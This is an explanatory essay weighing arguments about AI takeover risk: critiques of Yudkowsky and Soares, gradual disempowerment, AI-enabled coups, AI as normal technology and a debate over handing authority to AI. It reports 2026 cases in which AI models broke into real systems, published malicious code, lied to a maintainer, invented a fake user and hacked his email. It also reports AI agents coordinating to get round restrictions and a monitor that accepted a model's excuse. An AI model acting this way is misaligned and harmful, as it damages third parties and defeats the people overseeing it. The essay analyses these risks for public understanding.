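Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". Many people who share the authors' fears have the same reservation. The case for preventing a takeover has about five steps. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, each step has to be about 99% likely given the ones before it, and few of the arguments above look that strong.

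Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of multiplication. One of his examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave each of them about 50%:

0.5⁶ ≈ 2%

Trump won, and Yudkowsky argued that people rarely raise the later probabilities enough. A candidate who has survived three stages is evidently stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be well above 50%. People also forget that events can skip a stage. Both mistakes can occur in estimates of AI risk too, and a machine that defeated the first few safeguards would be more likely to defeat the next. Avoiding these mistakes removes a reason for a low estimate, but an estimate of 95% needs separate evidence. The chess comparison provides that evidence only for the part of the argument that assumes a hostile superintelligence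 already exists.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that no observation before the disaster could count against the book's theory. A believer can explain a model's good behavior by saying that it is too weak to rebel or is hiding its intentions, and can say that bad behavior was to be expected. This makes the theory hard to argue with or learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a theory about one final event need not predict much about the years before it. But they also claim that training produces drives nobody intended, and 2026 provided some evidence about that.

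### The break-ins of 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the exercise wrongly, so access was available. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found the fourth case only on a second search, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

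Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

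Throughout the episode, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation. Researchers then reran the episode from various points with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown single pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned towards the answer that let it continue.

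The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. An unreleased research model concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

These cases support the first half of the book's argument fairly well. Anthropic did not intend to build a reckless model, its pre-release tests did not reveal how reckless this one was, and afterwards it could not find a single cause in the training. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

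They give much less support to the second half. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the exercise. A machine that breaks into a company because it was told to find a secret fits the older worry about tasks pursued too literally, but does not show that the machine has developed goals of its own. In some runs the models tried to abandon the task. Later models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and its two successors about 30%. Ben Garfinkel had predicted this kind of gradual repair, although a simulation may not show what a model would do on the real internet.

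How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they were under each side's view. Suppose such break-ins were 90% likely if the book is right and 60% likely if it is wrong, since careless models and badly configured tests are common enough either way. Someone who gave the book a 10% chance of being right should then raise that to about 14%, and someone who gave it 50% should raise that to 60%.

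In a separate and worse case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By Christiano's account, reported in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the model then posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and met resistance from the person who maintained the project. It lied to him, hid the evidence, invented a user to support its request and broke into his email. So at least one model in 2026 did hide what it was doing, but apparently to finish its assignment, and its behaviour was still quite different from Sable's.

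### Christiano's three years

Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with anyone who tried to stop them as ineffective as a single citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought many people would probably die, but he considered a takeover terrible even if nobody did, because it would end human self-determination. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

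A week later he gave figures for a single year, speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, has him putting the risk of takeover closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year at the present pace. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he must think that on this path it would follow more than

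10% ÷ 33% ≈ 30%

of the time. Someone who shared his timeline and the book's near-certainty would put the risk for the year close to 33%. Christiano's warning therefore agrees with the book about the danger but falls well short of its title.

Christiano's remedy is also narrower. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take from several months to a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, explains that if a company built something dangerous and slowed down to make it safe, a rival could steal it and carry on. Christiano said that intruders with very little skill had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Once the algorithms are secure, he hopes AI systems will help work out how to control superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reject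 this plan, which is circular in the same way as I. J. Good's hope for a docile machine.

### A ban in Congress

When the book came out, Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that he found its proposed remedies even less likely than the disaster it describes. Within a year, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed similar measures in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

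Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's, because the bill would ban a machine that merely equalled people. The second definition in effect describes the possibility Turing raised in a 1951 talk. It covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

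The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among them the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. The deception criterion, read literally, would probably outlaw Mythos 5. Yudkowsky and Soares would limit chips instead. This has a practical advantage because inspectors can count chips before anyone trains a model, but often cannot know what the model can do until afterwards.

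Sanders's case relied on recent events more than on theory. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the break-ins and an episode in which over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round their restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. A press release for a bill is not a neutral source, but if this account is accurate, the episode involved the coordination that was missing from Anthropic's four cases.

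Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Cappelletti also writes that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

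The book's argument applies to superintelligence built by anyone, so a ban in one country would not be enough. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, and Sanders urged President Trump to work on limits with China's leader, Xi Jinping. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If two governments both believed, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the winner would die with everyone else, they would have little reason to race. A government that put the risk at 10% might still accept it rather than let the other side build superintelligence first.

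## Other accounts of what should be prevented

Whoever won a race to build superintelligence could do great harm with it, even if it obeyed every order. People might also lose control without any machine rebelling, or give it up because they thought machines would use it better. Some writers therefore think Bostrom and Yudkowsky concentrated on the wrong danger, or on only one of several. Others distrust the whole idea because of its origins.

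### Losing control slowly

Butler imagined people gradually becoming dependent on machines, Bostrom remarked in 1997 that some people might not mind a gradual displacement, and More expected slow change in 1998. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano explained how machine learning could cause such a displacement. He thought failure probably wouldn't come from a malicious system taking its makers by surprise.

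His explanation begins with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaign can find out by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her is harder, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Machine learning is very good at tasks that have a quick test, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

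Suppose a police force uses AI to choose among thousands of policies and judges them by reported crime. One policy prevents a tenth of all crimes. Another makes reporting so tedious that a third of victims give up. The second policy scores better, and the more policies the system tries, the more likely it is to find one like that. Officials can notice this and change the measure. Christiano expected that to work for a while, until the systems became too complicated for people to check without other AI systems, which would have the same fault. People would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

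Christiano also described a more violent ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well because that gains them influence. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn across a whole economy. During a war or a serious cyberattack, so many systems might fail together that people could not recover, or generals might give an order and find that nothing happened. He added that if progress was fast enough, he would expect something closer to the traditional picture, so his 2026 warning about a takeover within three years is less of a reversal than it seems.

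Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system sought power and every system did its job as asked. They reason that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century.

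People can influence a government by voting, and also by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight. Suppose a general strike stops everything that depends on human labour, and the government could end it with concessions worth 10% of national income. If human labour produces 60% of that income, conceding costs a sixth as much as the strike. If it produces only 5%, conceding costs twice as much as the strike, and the government loses less by waiting it out. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines that replaced them might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer depends on human labour to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens.

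They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can get. An ideology that AI systems passed among themselves would not need human followers, so it could keep spreading even if it ruined people.

People might see this coming and still fail to stop it. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that does not, and armies face the same pressure. Some remedies also make people more dependent. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, much as Moravec proposed for the period before robots succeed humanity. Nobody would go hungry, but everyone would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

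Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between losing influence and losing the means to live. If human incomes tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share of income would fall from, say, 60% to under 2%. They could buy three times as much of anything whose price stayed the same, but AI-run companies could outbid them for land and energy. People could therefore fail to notice the problem until food became expensive.

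The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, so laws and habits can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to run the country. No state has yet been able to dispense with nearly all of its citizens' labour.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. Losing influence would probably cause trouble early on, which could interrupt that progress. Millions of newly unemployed voters might demand a halt while governments still needed them, or companies might run short of customers and stop paying for data centres. The best time to act would be before human labour lost its value, when strikes could still be effective.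 Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for using that time.

### Coups with obedient machines

A dictator today needs generals, clerks and police officers, and any of them might refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check and let a few people, or even one, seize a country. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

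People plotting to seize power could replace officials with AI systems that are loyal to one leader. They could also build a secret loyalty into a system before a government or an army buys it. Or they could keep to themselves an AI that is better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Suppose a coup needs 100 officers to obey, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

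0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If 100 copies of one AI system do the same jobs and always make the same decision, the chance is 95%. The true difference is smaller, because real officers watch one another before choosing sides and a coup can survive a few refusals. But a plotter who controls how the machines are trained needs only one system to comply.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone, including a dictator, could make a superintelligence obey. If Davidson and colleagues are right, learning how to make one obey would make coups easier. They want AI companies to check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones, and governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers. These measures spread power out. A single international project might avoid a careless race, but it would also put everything needed for a coup in one place.

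Someone who shares Anders Sandberg's 1998 doubts could reply that rivals would also have powerful AI, and that no group is likely to get far enough ahead. This is a good reply to the fear that one company could overpower every government. It is less reassuring about a president who already commands the army, since he would need an advantage over his own citizens rather than over foreign laboratories.

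A coup could also lead to the takeover that Bostrom feared. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily bring in other people to monitor the systems. If the systems had goals of their own, they would never have a better opportunity to pursue them. The commenter did find a successful coup encouraging in one respect, because AI systems that could seize a country and then handed control to their owner would at least appear to be well aligned.

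### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a superintelligence that people must either align or never build. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

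Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital program for predicting sepsis did well when its makers tested it, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may increase indefinitely, but they deny that ability automatically brings power. Bostrom assumed that a sufficiently capable machine would become powerful, so he wanted to get its goals right. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from becoming powerful, by giving each system only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They expect businesses to do most of this unprompted, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Of the four driverless-car companies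 they compare, Waymo was the most cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless unit.

The essay leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap. Warwick expected armed forces to hand over control to machines, as did Kulveit and colleagues. Armed forces face a different problem from a taxi company because they may fear that the enemy's machines are faster.

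Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* defines as the ability to react quickly to unforeseen effects, instead of relying on prediction or trying to prevent all harm. For example, a resilient hospital can work on paper when its computers fail. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do a lot of damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for instance by concentrating AI in a few hands. But resilience helps only if people can still respond after something goes wrong, and Bostrom's main point about existential disasters was that they might not be able to.

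By late 2026, AI's abilities had grown faster than this picture might lead readers to expect. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, which is roughly an elevenfold increase per year. The research organization METR found that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI itself. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

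Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They said it would not do so at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They did not include mathematics in these examples, and they could point out that a person using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. They hold that AI is never more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them, but this matters less as people contribute less to the joint work.

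Their expectations about work have held up better. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan wrote that many companies and teams now have AI write almost all of their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations about control have a mixed record. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models support their list of controls, because ordinary precautions, such as cutting off internet access, could have prevented them. But Anthropic failed to use those controls properly, even though it had strong commercial reasons to do so.

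Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In his note on automation, he argued that AI companies stay in control partly because people still do the work between automated tasks. He thought that fully automated self-improvement could end this control, and that it would be a better target for regulation than computing power. So he disagrees with I. J. Good's successors about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but much less about whether one would be dangerous.

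Critics argue that slow change need not be ordinary change. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier inventions. Williams sympathises with the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments show only that change will be slower and less extreme than others expect, not that it will go in another direction. If he is right, people will have more time to prepare for a loss of control, but will still need to prepare.

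### Handing power over on purpose

In the accounts so far, people lose power against their will or without noticing. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a dispute about whether people should give some of it away. The report, published by Axios on 25 November, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said that some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

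Supporters of this view usually begin with driverless cars. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and machines would kill 8,000, insisting on human drivers would mean 32,000 more deaths a year. Supporters think the same reasoning will apply wherever AI becomes clearly better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease.

Mills connected this view with remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he had suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of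 OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier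 remarks.

The claim about Anthropic's employees comes from unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot easily judge how common the view is. Amodei's own remarks are public, and most of them concern particular uses of AI, which fits his reply. His distinction is sensible, but it leaves difficult cases in the middle. Anyone can count a self-driving car's crashes, and its owner can go back to driving. Deciding how to distribute income looks more like governing than completing a task. People disagree about what distribution is fair, so no similar count could show that a machine had got it right.

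It may be more useful to ask whether people could reverse a decision. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can return to timers within a day, but after 30 years of AI-run courts, a country may have no judges left. Kaczynski expected people to lose control through decisions that, like the one about courts, become hard to reverse.

A freely chosen handover would not be a takeover in the usual sense, because people would have consented to it. But if 60% of voters gave an AI system permanent control of the national budget, the other 40% and everyone born later would live under a power they had never accepted and could not remove.

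Some people in the industry expect a handover of control to AI without wanting one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not the belief that it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a large AI company who thought humanity's only remaining option was to be ruled by a hopefully benevolent AI. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he feared extinction more. Such resignation could make a handover more likely, because few people work hard to prevent something they consider certain.

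If Kulveit and colleagues are right, competition could produce a handover even if every executive opposed it, as companies kept selling systems that replace human decisions. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes a related complaint from Amodei that his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Anthropic sells the same kind of automation, so the problem applies to it too. Amodei did accept that AI may need limits on how independently it builds its successors.

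### Where the idea came from

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil had reworked an old pattern from Jewish and Christian belief, in which the present world is flawed, a great transformation is near, and people will then live in a perfect world with better bodies. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), traced the ambition to build general AI through transhumanism and the Extropians back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the same group of ideologies underlies both the promise of utopia and the warnings of extinction.

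Critics of the idea's origins may be claiming that those origins explain whose views were heard, that talk of takeover draws attention away from present harms, or that the argument for takeover risk is wrong.

There is good evidence that where these ideas came from affected who was heard. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed their ideas among transhumanists on a mailing list, and a few rich admirers, including Elon Musk, later gave the subject money and publicity. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, goes further, accusing today's technology "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe.

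But origins cannot explain all the attention. Turing and Good described machines taking control long before the Extropians list existed, and Stuart Russell reached similar conclusions from within mainstream computer science. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. That may be true of some executives, but it does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to shut down most of what the industry is trying to build.

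There is weaker evidence that the subject crowds out discussion of present harms. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, wrote that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI that September, as they seemed to at least once a year. This is an informed observer's impression, and it does not show what people would otherwise have discussed.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. A 2026 survey cited by Castro fits this result. It found that 77% of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, in a year with many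 warnings about superintelligence.

Legislators may differ from the public because their time is limited. If a committee holds ten hearings a year and gives four of them to superintelligence, it has six left for everything else, unless it adds more. So Sinha could be right about governments even if Hoes and Gilardi are right about the public. To find out, someone would have to compare hearings, staff and research money before and after the warnings began.

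Neither claim, even if true, would make the argument that AI could take over false. Leo Szilard had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the reaction still proved possible. Whether a capable machine would resist being switched off depends on how engineers build and train it, not on who first worried about it. A danger can also be real even if it takes attention away from other problems. Torres rejects the movement but does not dismiss the technology, and in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent.

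The origin of an opinion affects how far we should trust it. If a hundred experts took their view from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. If some of them also hoped for immortality, that is a reason to check their timelines carefully. The same caution applies to an executive whose company earns more if the public believes AI is easy to control.
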